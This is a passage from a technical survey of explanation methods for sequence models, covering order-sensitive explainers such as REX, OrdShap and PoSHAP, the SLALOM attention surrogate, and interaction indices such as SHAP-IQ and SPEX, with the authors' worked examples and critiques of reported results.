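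Each explanation is correct but incomplete. Replacing either 1 destroys the pair for every model, but moving a symbol would have told the models apart. For 1 2 1 3 4 5 6 7, only the any-pair model still answers yes, and for 2 1 1 3 4 5 6 7, only the opening-pair model answers no. An ordinary Shapley calculation includes no such queries. Transformers trained on the same tasks gave nearly the same results, so the failure does not come from ignoring whether a model uses a hidden state or attention. A black-box explainer can get the missing information from the model's input-output behaviour by sending different inputs.

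### REX: rules that mention position

*REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) starts from two sentences classified by a sentiment LSTM. The model labels "He never fails in any exam" positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" negative. Anchors returns contradictory rules for them, since the presence of "never" and "fails" is enough for a positive output under the first rule and for a negative output under the second. Each rule can hold among the altered copies of its own sentence because the two words are as far apart in every copy as they were in the original.

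REX leaves the explainer's algorithm alone and changes what goes into it. It first adds new conditions, or predicates, that an explanation can use. A two-feature predicate states that two words both occur and constrains the distance between them. The one that REX gives for the first exam sentence is

$$\exists\, i, j:\quad z_i = \text{never} \;\wedge\; z_j = \text{fails} \;\wedge\; j - i = 1$$

where $z$ is any altered copy of the sentence and $i$ and $j$ are positions in it. For the second sentence, the last condition becomes $j - i \ge 2$. A one-feature predicate states that a word occurs and constrains its absolute position. For "I hate that man but love her", which the network labels positive, the anchor requires "love" anywhere and "but" in position 3 or later. Anchors can add such predicates to its rules like any others. In LIME, each predicate becomes another zero-or-one feature with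 its own coefficient. Liu and Zhang stop at two words per predicate, partly because people find more complicated relations hard to understand.

The new predicates would be useless if every copy had the same order and length, so REX also changes the perturbations. It deletes any number of words, swaps two neighbouring words, and then uses the original explainer to replace words. Deleting "attends any lecture, so he" from the second exam sentence leaves the first exam sentence, and the output flips to positive. Swapping "fails" with "in" in the first sentence gives "He never in fails any exam", which separates the two key words but is ungrammatical. Liu and Zhang decided against shuffling whole sentences because it would take longer and because a simple explanation fits a larger set of inputs less well.

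They tested REX on a sentiment LSTM, a sentiment transformer (DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT) and a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. They generated 10,000 altered copies of each input and used the explanation to predict the network's output on them. Coverage is again the share of copies to which the explanation applies, and precision is the share of those for which it correctly predicts the output. A LIME surrogate counts as applying to a copy if its value is far enough from zero (0.1 for sentiment, 0.05 for anomalies).

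| Explainer and network | Precision | Precision with REX | Coverage | Coverage with REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, sentiment LSTM | 93.5% | 95.8% | 5.1% | 12.3% |
| Anchors, sentiment transformer | 91.1% | 94.0% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Anchors, anomaly detector | 99.3% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| LIME, sentiment LSTM | 75.4% | 80.1% | 10.0% | 46.3% |
| LIME, sentiment transformer | 80.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 51.1% |
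| LIME, anomaly detector | 75.3% | 88.1% | 8.2% | 30.7% |

The improvement is large, but the test favours REX. REX's own perturbation step produced all the copies, so many had missing or reordered words. Read strictly, an ordinary anchor applies only to sentences of the original length, so its coverage of these copies is low partly by definition. The anomaly results come from only nine inputs, and there Anchors gained about four points of coverage but lost almost six points of precision.

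It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from order. In the later version of the paper, Liu and Zhang say that the ordinary LIME features check whether the $i$-th word of the copy is the $i$-th word of the original. If "He" is deleted from the first exam sentence, every other word moves up one place and no longer matches, whereas the usual bag-of-words LIME would still count "never" and "fails" as present. The two-feature predicates also let a linear surrogate represent interactions. For "Bob is not a bad boy", LIME again gave both "not" and "bad" positive weights, while REX gave each a negative weight and gave "not" before "bad" a large positive weight. This corrects the explanation, but a term for the pair that ignored order would correct much of it too. In an ablation on LIME, the one-feature and two-feature predicates each helped alone and helped more together, but the experiment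 did not include a bag-of-words LIME or pairs without positions, which would have isolated the contribution of order.

### The later version, and a comparison with a tailored explainer

The expanded version, *ReX* by Liu and Zhang (2025), adds KernelSHAP and tests larger networks, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. For LIME and KernelSHAP, it measures how often the surrogate matches the network's label on altered inputs. The ordinary surrogates did little better than guessing. For a BERT sentiment model, REX raised KernelSHAP's accuracy from 58.0% to 83.8% and LIME's from 55.8% to 68.2%. The gains were smaller for Llama 2, where KernelSHAP's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 61.8%. Anchors again gained coverage at about the same precision, except on the nine anomaly inputs, where its precision fell from 90.4% to 89.1%.

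Liu and Zhang also compared these surrogates with DecompX, an architecture-specific explainer that traces how information from each token passes through BERT's layers. DecompX scored 60.8%. Liu and Zhang conclude that REX allows model-agnostic explainers to outperform a leading model-specific one on the network it was built for, but the comparison is stronger evidence for adding position and pair terms than for using model-agnostic explainers. DecompX did slightly better than LIME and KernelSHAP when none of the three could represent position, and only explainers with a richer set of features beat it. It was also designed to divide one output among the tokens, whereas the test measures how well the scores predict outputs on thousands of rearranged sentences.

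The computing time REX adds depends on the network. Explaining the small LSTM with LIME took 0.15 seconds without REX and about 4 seconds with it, because the regression has many more terms to fit. With Llama 2, running the network takes nearly all the time, and REX increased the total from 240 to 242 seconds.

Liu and Zhang also ran a study with 19 computer science undergraduates who had taken machine learning courses but had never used explanation techniques. The students saw five sentences with explanations and predicted the LSTM's output on ten new versions of each, or said "I don't know". With ordinary anchors, they answered 43.9% of the time, and 48.3% of those answers were correct. With REX's anchors, they answered 68.8% of the time, and 87.3% of those answers were correct. On one of the five sentences, only 18.1% of answers with ordinary anchors were correct, far below the 50% expected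 from random guessing.

The new sentences again came from REX's perturbation step. Liu and Zhang report that in 24.8% of all answers, students applied an ordinary anchor to a sentence of a different length when they should have answered that they didn't know. The mistake is understandable, because nothing in a rule consisting of "never" and "fails" shows that it is limited to six-word sentences. The study is good evidence that people overextend rules without positions, but 19 people and five sentences are too few to estimate by how much.

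### Separate scores for words and their places

Lu and Datta had already found a way to score how much order matters, which a rule containing a distance does not do. They treat a sequence of $n$ words as a game with $2n$ players, two for each word: its occurrence and its place. If a word's occurrence is missing from a subset, another token replaces the word. If its place is missing, the word trades places at random with the other words whose places are missing. The usual Shapley formula then gives every word an occurrence score and an order score, and the $2n$ scores add up to the output minus the baseline.

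Positions can be absolute, meaning that words whose positions are present stay exactly where they were, or relative, meaning that those words can shift along the sentence as long as they keep their arrangement. For the adjacent-pair model, the relative version still assigns the order scores to the two matching symbols, because the model responds to the pair anywhere in the sentence. For the opening-pair model, it spreads the scores over all the symbols, because almost any rearrangement moves the pair away from the start.

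In the test with eight symbols, the absolute scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct explanation for the LSTMs, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values. Part of the difference was inevitable, since the correct explanation includes order scores and ordinary Shapley values have none. Lu and Datta also tested gradient-based explainers on the transformer, using its position codes to compute separate gradients for words and positions. These had correlations of 0.05 to 0.40, compared with 0.96 for their black-box scores. They suggest that the correlations were low because moving smoothly between position codes takes the network through combinations that correspond to no real sequence. This gradient method does not apply to LSTMs, which have no position codes.

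The most convincing evidence comes from predicting failures. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but a BERT model usually classified such pairs as implications. Other researchers had tried to repair this model, some by adding reversed sentences to the training data and others by retraining it on examples that a bag-of-words model cannot learn. For swapped nouns, ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for both repaired models, while the order-sensitive scores differed. Both repairs had made shared words count less toward "implies", but only the retraining on hard examples had made the model rely more on order.

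If that was right, the model trained on reversed sentences had merely become less likely to predict that one sentence implies another when both contain the same words. Lu and Datta tested this by giving both models pairs of identical sentences, where the first always implies the second. The model retrained on hard examples got 94% right, and the model trained on reversed sentences got only 64%. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had tested for is better evidence that an explanation is faithful than a good score on a deletion test.

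The order scores showed that BERT and DistilBERT barely used word order in "not good", perhaps because "not" already counts as negative. Lu and Datta then appended phrases to positive sentences without changing their sentiment, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie", and both models' accuracy fell to 85%. RoBERTa and StructBERT, which had larger order scores for "not good", made no mistakes. Adding a comma before the phrase raised accuracy to 99% for BERT and 96% for DistilBERT.

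The other experiment tested whether language models choose "is" or "are" to agree with a distant subject. On one type of sentence, DistilBERT's absolute order score for the subject exceeded the relative score by 0.12, which suggests that the model relied on the subject's position in the whole sentence. Adding a meaningless symbol at the start, which shifts every word by one place, cut its accuracy from 92% to 79%. On another type, where the gap between the scores was 0.04, accuracy fell only from 91% to 86%.

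### OrdShap: a score for every position

In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) examine how a feature's contribution would change if the feature were at a different position in the sequence. They describe their method as the first to separate the effect of a feature's value from the effect of its position. Lu and Datta had separated the two effects three years earlier, though with a different definition, and the OrdShap experiments do not include Lu and Datta's method.

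Hill and colleagues illustrate the idea with items drawn from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. A left and a right glove together are worth 2 if they come after a bag. The sequence is hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. All the hats come before the bag and there is no left glove, so the total is 0. Removing items cannot change that, so all six Shapley values are zero. These values correctly divide an output of zero, but they don't show that the hats and the bag would be valuable in another order.

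For a sequence of $d$ features, OrdShap produces a matrix with one row per feature and one column per position. Let $\phi_i(\sigma)$ be the Shapley value of feature $i$ when the sequence is in the order $\sigma$. The entry for feature $i$ at position $\ell$ is the average over all orders that put $i$ there:

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(d-1)!} \sum_{\sigma:\ i \text{ at } \ell} \phi_i(\sigma)$$

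We can work out the matrix for the hats by hand. When a hat follows the bag, the 3 points depend on both items, so each gets half, or 1.5. A hat in position 3 follows the bag if the bag is in position 1 or 2, which happens in two fifths of the orders, so its entry is $1.5 \times 2/5 = 0.6$. The bag gets 1.5 for each hat that follows it, so it gets 4.5 in position 1, where all the hats follow it.

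| Item | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each right glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Value importance is the average of a row. Position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row, so a positive number means that the feature contributes more when it comes later. (Hill and colleagues' text gives the hat a strongly negative slope, but this must be a slip, since by their own payoffs the hat gains from moving later and the bag loses.)

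The value importances add up to $3 \times 0.75 + 2.25 = 4.5$, the average payoff over all possible orders, while the payoff of the actual sequence is 0. OrdShap therefore divides up a different quantity than KernelSHAP does. Lu and Datta's scores would add up to 0 here, with negative scores for order exactly offsetting the positive scores for the occurrence of the hats and the bag. Their scores are easier to use for explaining why the model produced a particular output. OrdShap's matrix is better suited to exploring what would happen if an event came earlier or later.

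An exact matrix would require every subset in every order, which is out of reach for all but the shortest sequences. Hill and colleagues offer a sampling method that estimates the whole matrix, and a faster regression that estimates only the two summary scores. The regression extends KernelSHAP's additive surrogate by a position term. For a subset $S$ of features in a given order, it approximates the change in output from the baseline by

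$$\sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\alpha_i + (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})\,\beta_i\bigr]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the current position of feature $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the middle position, $\alpha_i$ is the value importance and $\beta_i$ the position importance.

### Hospital stays and film reviews

The first check used sequences of ten tokens with known effects. One token contributed 2 at any position, another contributed $0.1i^2$ at position $i$, and a third contributed the sum of the two. The other four were negative versions of these three and a token with no effect. Existing explainers mixed up the tokens, because a score near 2 could come from any of the first three at some position. OrdShap's two scores separated all seven types. But all the position effects in this test grew steadily from the start of the sequence to the end. A token that mattered at both ends but not in the middle could have a slope of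 zero, and someone who looked only at the summary scores would conclude that its position didn't matter.

For the main experiments, Hill and colleagues trained transformers on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each record lists the tests, drugs and infusions of the first 12 hours, up to 150 tokens, and the networks predict either death or a stay of at least three days. They also used a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews, with whole sentences as the units to move. To test position importance, they moved the highest-ranked features to the end of the sequence if their slopes were positive and to the start if they were negative, then recorded the probability of the class the network had originally predicted. If the slopes are right, that probability should rise or stay the same.

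| Network | OrdShap | Best other explainer | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, long stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The numbers are average probabilities as more features move, and higher is better. The other explainers, such as LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, are not designed to indicate which way to move a feature. As expected, they did about as well as random scores, so the useful comparison is between OrdShap and the random scores. OrdShap found real effects of position in the hospital models, especially for eICU, but very little effect in the film-review model, where the order of sentences hardly affected the output.

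To test value importance, they masked the highest-ranked features or kept only those, shuffled the sequence, and checked whether the network's prediction stayed the same. OrdShap did best in nine of ten comparisons, and KernelSHAP did better on one measure for film reviews. Many margins were tiny (0.899 against 0.898 in one case, with a standard error of about 0.011), and shuffling the input favours OrdShap because it averages over shuffles.

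In one patient's record, KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score, which might suggest that having the test was itself important. OrdShap, which adds a separate score for position, attributed most of the test's importance to its position, with a late test pointing to a longer stay. Hill and colleagues find this plausible because the test is routine and reveals little about a patient by itself. A clinician would want to know whether the network relied on the test's presence or its position, although neither score shows that the timing of the test affects the patient.

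OrdShap takes much longer to run than KernelSHAP. For long stays in MIMIC-III, KernelSHAP took 0.7 seconds per explanation and OrdShap's regression method took 27 seconds. OrdShap's sampling method, which is the only one of its two methods that gives the full matrix, took about 23 minutes for these stays and 41 minutes for long stays in eICU.

### Early or late, near or far

REX and OrdShap both treat the network as a black box, but they answer different questions about order. OrdShap measures the effect of coming early or late. REX can also express that two words must be close together, and it names both words. Applying OrdShap's definitions to Lu and Datta's example, 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, makes the difference clear. Suppose that a model outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that replacement symbols never form a pair by chance. Each of the two 1s then gets these scores:

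| Model | Ordinary Shapley value | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening pair | 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.010 |
| Adjacent pair | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Any pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, OrdShap distinguishes the models. But it gives the adjacent-pair model a position importance of zero, even though that model depends entirely on the two symbols being neighbours. A symbol is as likely to be next to the other one near the start as near the end, so the slope is zero. The dependence on order shows up only as a lower value importance, because the two symbols are neighbours in just a quarter of all orders. REX's two-feature predicate can express the actual condition, which is a distance of one between the symbols.

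REX also has limitations. Its rules don't give the size of an effect, although the coefficients of its linear surrogates do. In the text experiments with the 2025 version, the two words of a predicate could be at most five places apart. Liu and Zhang assume that longer-distance relations have little influence, but this limit can exclude relations such as the agreement between a verb and a distant subject. A 20-word sentence also has far more possible predicates than words, so several predicates may fit the network's outputs about equally well.

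### Are rearranged inputs realistic?

Masking already produces unrealistic inputs, and rearranging a sequence adds to the problem. A shuffled hospital record, for example, can place a follow-up test before the treatment. Lu and Datta defend shuffling because they aim to explain the model, not the data. They argue that learning how a model uses order requires breaking the link between words and their usual positions. Their experiments give this argument some support, because the failures they predicted from shuffled sentences also appeared in ordinary ones, such as the film reviews that end with "not gonna lie".

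The defence is weaker for a network that fails on shuffled input. Lu and Datta consider the extreme case of a model that returns the same neutral output for every rearranged sequence. All the order scores are then equal, and in a long sequence they are much larger than the scores for the words. A user learns that order matters but not which words' order. OrdShap's scores for the same model would be close to zero in a long sequence, because nearly every shuffle gives the neutral output and the one order that works barely affects the average. A user could easily take this to mean that neither the words nor their order matters much. Comparing the sum of the value importances with the actual output would reveal the problem.

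REX originally allowed only one swap between neighbours, which kept its copies closer to real sentences but explored fewer orders. The 2025 definition allows a swap between any two positions. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that realistic perturbations are hard to find for some data, such as stock prices. As a partial remedy for medical records, Hill and colleagues propose grouping the tokens from each visit, ignoring their order within it, and using the real times of the visits as positions.

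An explainer can also leave every element in place. In *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, Dickinson and Meyer (2022) run KernelSHAP on many peptides (short chains of amino acids, here 8 to 10 long) and average the scores for each amino acid at each position. The resulting heatmap shows where in the chain each amino acid matters. Sood and Craven, in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, also look for patterns across a whole dataset, using a permutation-based method for models of data that change over time.

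Dickinson and Meyer made a heatmap for an LSTM that predicts how strongly peptides bind to an immune protein of rhesus macaques. It largely matched a pattern known from laboratory experiments, in which serine or threonine is favoured in position 2. They also checked whether an amino acid's score changed with the other amino acids in the chain. In a model that predicts how large a peptide is as it drifts through gas, immediate neighbours and amino acids seven to nine places apart influenced each other's scores more than those at distances in between. That fits the chemistry, since neighbours touch and a flexible chain can bring its ends together.

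PoSHAP avoids shuffled sequences, though KernelSHAP still fills gaps with amino acids from other peptides. PoSHAP requires many sequences in which a given position means the same thing, as it does in a peptide but not in a film review. Because it compares different peptides, an apparent effect of position may be due to other ways in which they tend to differ. It can compare types of model without examining their internals. When Dickinson and Meyer trained two tree-based models on the gas data, one produced a heatmap similar to the LSTM's but showed weaker links between positions. The other lacked the strong effect of histidine or arginine at the start of the chain. Retraining the LSTM with different settings left its heatmap almost unchanged, so these differences probably came from the type of model rather than chance in training.

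## Transformers and additive scores: the SLALOM surrogate

LIME, KernelSHAP and most of the order-sensitive explainers represent an output as a sum of scores. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that a sum is the wrong form for a transformer. They prove that a simplified transformer cannot compute a function that sums a weight for each token, and they propose a surrogate, SLALOM, that imitates the attention operation. SLALOM is unusual because its form comes from one architecture, but fitting it requires only queries to the model.

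### One, two or three copies of "perfect"

Suppose a classifier judges film reviews by adding up word weights. Its output is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a positive and a negative review:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 and $b$ is zero, one copy of the word scores 1.5, two copies score 3 and three score 4.5.

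A transformer without position codes treats these inputs differently. Every copy of "perfect" starts as the same vector, so all the copies have the same query, key and value. Comparing identical queries with identical keys gives identical results, and because attention weights sum to one, each of the $n$ copies gets a weight of $1/n$. If $u$ is the value vector of "perfect", attention returns

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u = u$$

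for any $n$. The layer adds this to the vector that the position already held, which doesn't depend on $n$ either. The network therefore gives the same output for one, two or three copies, whereas the additive model has to rise by 1.5 each time.

Adding attention heads or layers doesn't help. Each head returns its own constant. After the first layer, every position again holds the same vector, which doesn't depend on $n$, so the second layer faces the same situation as the first. In models such as GPT-2, which block attention to later positions, the third copy gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the three copies it can attend to, and the result is unchanged. The proof also covers additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

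Leemann and colleagues show the same behaviour in a real four-layer BERT model. BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6 and "worst worst" at −2.5. An additive model with position-dependent weights can match all four scores if a second "perfect" adds 0 and a second "worst" adds 0.1. It must then score "worst perfect" at −2.6, but BERT scored it at 0.0, close to the average of the two words' scores.

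### A value and an importance for each word

The proposed surrogate is called SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token $t$ two scores. The value $v(t)$ is the output when the token stands alone, and the importance $s(t)$ determines how much the token counts when others are present. The output is a weighted average of the values:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(t_j)}}$$

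Adding the same number to every importance leaves the weights unchanged, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances to make the scores unique.

In a two-word review, suppose "great" has $v = 3$ and $s = 0$, and "dull" has $v = -2$ and $s = \ln 2$. The exponentials of $s$ are 1 and 2, so "great" gets a weight of 1/3 and "dull" gets 2/3. The output is $3/3 - 4/3 = -1/3$, whereas adding the values would give +1. A second "great" changes the weights to 1/4 for each "great" and 1/2 for "dull", which raises the output to 0.5. "Great great" without "dull" scores 3, the same as a single "great".

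The two scores can distinguish words that would look alike under a single score. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it raised the output when it stood alone but had little effect next to other words. "Bad" and "fun" both had high importance, with values of opposite sign.

However, a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. In the earlier sentiment example, no choice of importances can average the scores of "not" (−1) and "bad" (−2) to the +2 of "not bad". SLALOM can therefore show that one word outweighs another, but not that one word reverses another's effect. It also ignores word order and gives a repeated word the same two scores each time. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

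### Recovering the scores from queries

If a network is exactly a SLALOM, a user can find all its scores with $2|V|-1$ queries, where $|V|$ is the number of different tokens. Querying each token alone gives the values. Each remaining token then needs one query in which it is paired with a reference token of different value. For a token $a$ and a reference $r$, the share of attention that $a$ gets is

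$$g = \frac{F(a,r) - F(r)}{F(a) - F(r)}, \qquad s(a) - s(r) = \ln\frac{g}{1-g}$$

For "great" and "dull" this takes three queries, which return 3 for "great" alone, −2 for "dull" alone and −1/3 for both together. The share of "great" is $(-1/3 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 1/3$, so its importance is $\ln 2$ below that of "dull", which is the correct difference.

Real networks follow the formula only roughly, and the division magnifies small deviations when the two values are close. Leemann and colleagues therefore use more queries and fit the scores by minimising the squared error, in one of two ways:

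- SLALOM-eff draws random two-token sequences from the words of the text, queries the network on them and adjusts both sets of scores by gradient descent. The short inputs make the queries cheap.
- SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random tokens from the full text. It then alternates between finding the best values for the current importances and the best importances for the current values.

SLALOM-eff describes how the network reacts to word pairs such as "dull great", which are unlike any real review, while SLALOM-fidel describes how it reacts to inputs close to the text that the user wants explained. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction took 2.0 seconds with SLALOM-eff, 3.8 with SLALOM-fidel, 3.9 with LIME and 11.6 with KernelSHAP.

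To compare SLALOM with ordinary attributions, we need to combine each token's two scores into one. One way is to give each token a multiplier that goes from 1 (present) to 0 (absent) and take the derivative at 1, which gives $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F)$, where $F$ is the output for the whole text. Leemann and colleagues drop $F$ and use $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$, which they call the linearised score, but this can change the sign. Suppose a review consists of "great" with a value of 3 and "good" with a value of 1, with equal importance. The output is 2. Removing "good" would raise it to 3, so the derivative for "good" is negative (−0.5), while its linearised score is positive.

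### How well SLALOM describes trained networks

The first experiment tested whether transformers learn an additive rule when the data follow one. Leemann and colleagues generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, gave each word a weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and sampled each text's label according to the sum of its word weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models of different depths, then tested them on inputs that repeated the word "perfect" more and more times. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while fully connected networks came close to the correct straight line.

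Texts that repeat a single word are very rare in such data, so this mostly tests how the networks extrapolate. A fairer comparison fitted surrogates to the trained models' outputs on 10,000 new texts of the usual kind. For a one-layer BERT, the mean squared error was 0.07 with SLALOM and 0.26 with a linear model. For a twelve-layer BERT, the errors were 0.19 and 0.45, and for a one-layer GPT-2 they were closer, at 0.17 and 0.20. The additive model with position-dependent weights did worst, with errors up to 0.72. Because it includes the linear model as a special case, its larger errors must be partly due to how it was fitted. When the training data followed a SLALOM rule instead, the transformers learned it almost perfectly, and the fitted scores were close to the original ones.

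Leemann and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP on the repeated word and found that the scores for each "perfect" were above the true weight of 1.5 in short sequences and below it in long ones. They treat this as a failure of additive explanations, because the scores no longer reveal the rule behind the data. But if a network gives the same output for any number of copies, each copy's share of that output shrinks as copies are added. KernelSHAP accurately described a network that had not learned the rule.

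SLALOM's strongest result on real film reviews is its fidelity. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict how much the output would change. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, a version of LRP for transformers. LIME, KernelSHAP and LRP had similar errors. Part of the gain may come from the fitting data, since SLALOM-fidel was fitted to copies with up to five tokens deleted, which closely resemble the test, while LIME normally also uses copies with much more of the text missing. Fitting an additive surrogate to the same small deletions would have shown how much the softmax form contributes.

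SLALOM had no advantage over KernelSHAP in the tests that use only the ranking of tokens. The table shows averages over the three types of transformer and, for SLALOM's linearised scores, uses the better of the two fitting methods.

| Test | SLALOM | KernelSHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, film reviews (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Deletion, film reviews (higher is better) | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.850 |
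| Insertion, restaurant reviews (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Deletion, restaurant reviews (higher is better) | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.788 |

The caption for the tied scores of 0.032 labels them as deletion results, but the text and appendix show that they come from the insertion test. On restaurant reviews, SLALOM-fidel, the version with the best fidelity, scored only 0.687 in the deletion test. Evidently, predicting the effect of small random deletions well does not guarantee finding the most influential words.

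The comparison with human judgement used restaurant reviews in which people had marked the words that decided the rating. The measure is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for random scores. SLALOM's importances averaged 0.72 across the three transformers, against 0.71 for both LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.74 for LRP. The differences are small, and agreement with people shows only that the scores are plausible.

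For BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, the importances scored 0.71. For Mamba, which has no attention, the importances scored 0.44, worse than guessing, although the values scored 0.62. Leemann and colleagues recommend SLALOM only for models known to have attention-like behaviour.

One of their results complicates this advice. They also applied SLALOM to a small fully connected network that reads a review as a list of word frequencies, adjusted for how common each word is. This network has no attention either, yet SLALOM beat LIME and KernelSHAP on the insertion and deletion tests. Programs often scale such lists to a fixed length, and when they do, repeating a word changes nothing there either. The relevant property may therefore be averaging, which a network can do without attention.

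A case study gives more direct evidence that the scores are useful. In a BERT sentiment model, SLALOM assigned strongly negative values and high importance to several words that are not clearly negative, including "somehow", "probably", "however" and "surprised". Leemann and colleagues then made four small edits to a positive review, adding some of these words but leaving its meaning essentially unchanged, and the model classified the edited review as negative.

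### What the proof leaves out

Unlike the network in the proof, the networks in these experiments add position codes, and BERT also puts a special start token before every text. The proof does not apply to a network with either feature. With a start token, for example, that token takes a share of the attention that shrinks as copies of "perfect" are added, so the output can depend on the number of copies.

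It is even possible to build an additive model this way, at least in the simplified architecture of the proof. Let attention give equal weight to the start token and all $n$ words. Let each word's value vector hold its weight $w(t_i)$ in the first place and 0 in the second, and let the start token hold 0 and 1. Attention then returns

$$\left(\frac{\sum_i w(t_i)}{n+1},\ \frac{1}{n+1}\right)$$

and dividing the first number by the second gives exactly the sum of the weights. The layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position after attention, can approximate this division as closely as needed for texts up to a fixed length, provided it is large enough. A position code that marks the first word can replace the start token.

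Leemann and colleagues argue that position codes make no practical difference, because to be additive the feed-forward part would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far more texts than a network of realistic size can memorise. But with equal attention weights there is nothing to memorise, because one division works for all texts. Their experiments support their view better, since BERT and GPT-2 have position codes and still did not learn the additive rule. The finding is therefore about what these networks tend to learn in training, not what transformers can represent.

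The theorem rules out a single list of word weights that gives the right output for every text. LIME and KernelSHAP instead fit new coefficients for each text, so "perfect" may get 2.5 in one review and 0.3 in another. Any output can be divided into Shapley values, whatever the architecture.

The repeated-word argument also does not apply when an explainer replaces words instead of deleting them, because the length stays the same. Suppose a network averages the values of its tokens with equal weights, and an explainer replaces missing words with a neutral token of value 0. For "great good", with values of 3 and 1, the output is 2 with both words, 1.5 with only "great", 0.5 with only "good" and 0 with neither. An additive surrogate fits these outputs perfectly. How much an additive explanation misses near one text must therefore be measured, and the best measurements come from research on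 a different repair.

### Scoring combinations of words

Instead of changing how word scores combine, an explainer can keep the sum and add terms for groups of words. For two words $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other words, the interaction is what the pair contributes beyond its members' separate contributions:

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T)$$

For "not bad" with no other words, this is $2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5$. In a longer text, the result depends on $T$, and an interaction index is a weighted average over all choices of $T$.

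The Shapley value is the standard score for single words, but no index has become standard for groups of words. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) lists three extensions of the Shapley value that rest on different conditions. The Shapley interaction index gives "not", "bad" and the pair scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 5, which add up to 7 although the output is only 2. The Shapley-Taylor index requires the scores to add up to the output and gives −1, −2 and 5. These scores are easier to read here because they show two negative words and a strongly positive combination. The SHAP-IQ sampling method can estimate any of these indices. It rewrites each index as a weighted sum of model outputs in which only the weights depend on the group, so every query helps to estimate the score of every group.

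The number of groups is the main obstacle. Twenty words form 190 pairs, but a thousand words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, earlier methods could handle only about 20 features. Their own method reaches about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter, and it looks for these without listing all the candidates. It writes the output for a set $S$ of words as

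$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

where each coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to one group of words $T$. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches. For "not bad" the coefficients are −0.25 for the empty group, −0.75 for "not", −0.25 for "bad" and 1.25 for the pair, which is the largest.

SPEX finds the large coefficients with a technique from telecommunications. It chooses masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. If most coefficients are close to zero, a bin often contains only one large one. Shifting the masks in a planned way flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group. SPEX treats the pattern as a noisy message and decodes it with an error-correcting code to identify the group. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other bins, which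 may reveal more large coefficients, and repeats the process.

Kang and colleagues measure fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs on randomly masked copies that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value below 0 means that the surrogate does worse than always predicting the average. For "not bad", the best additive surrogate reaches 0.29 and the surrogate built from Shapley values gets −0.43, while adding a term for the pair gives 1. They test a DistilBERT model on film reviews. They also test a Llama 3.2 model on arithmetic questions about texts, with words as features, and on questions that combine facts from several articles, with sentences as features.

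| Task and number of features | LIME | KernelSHAP | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
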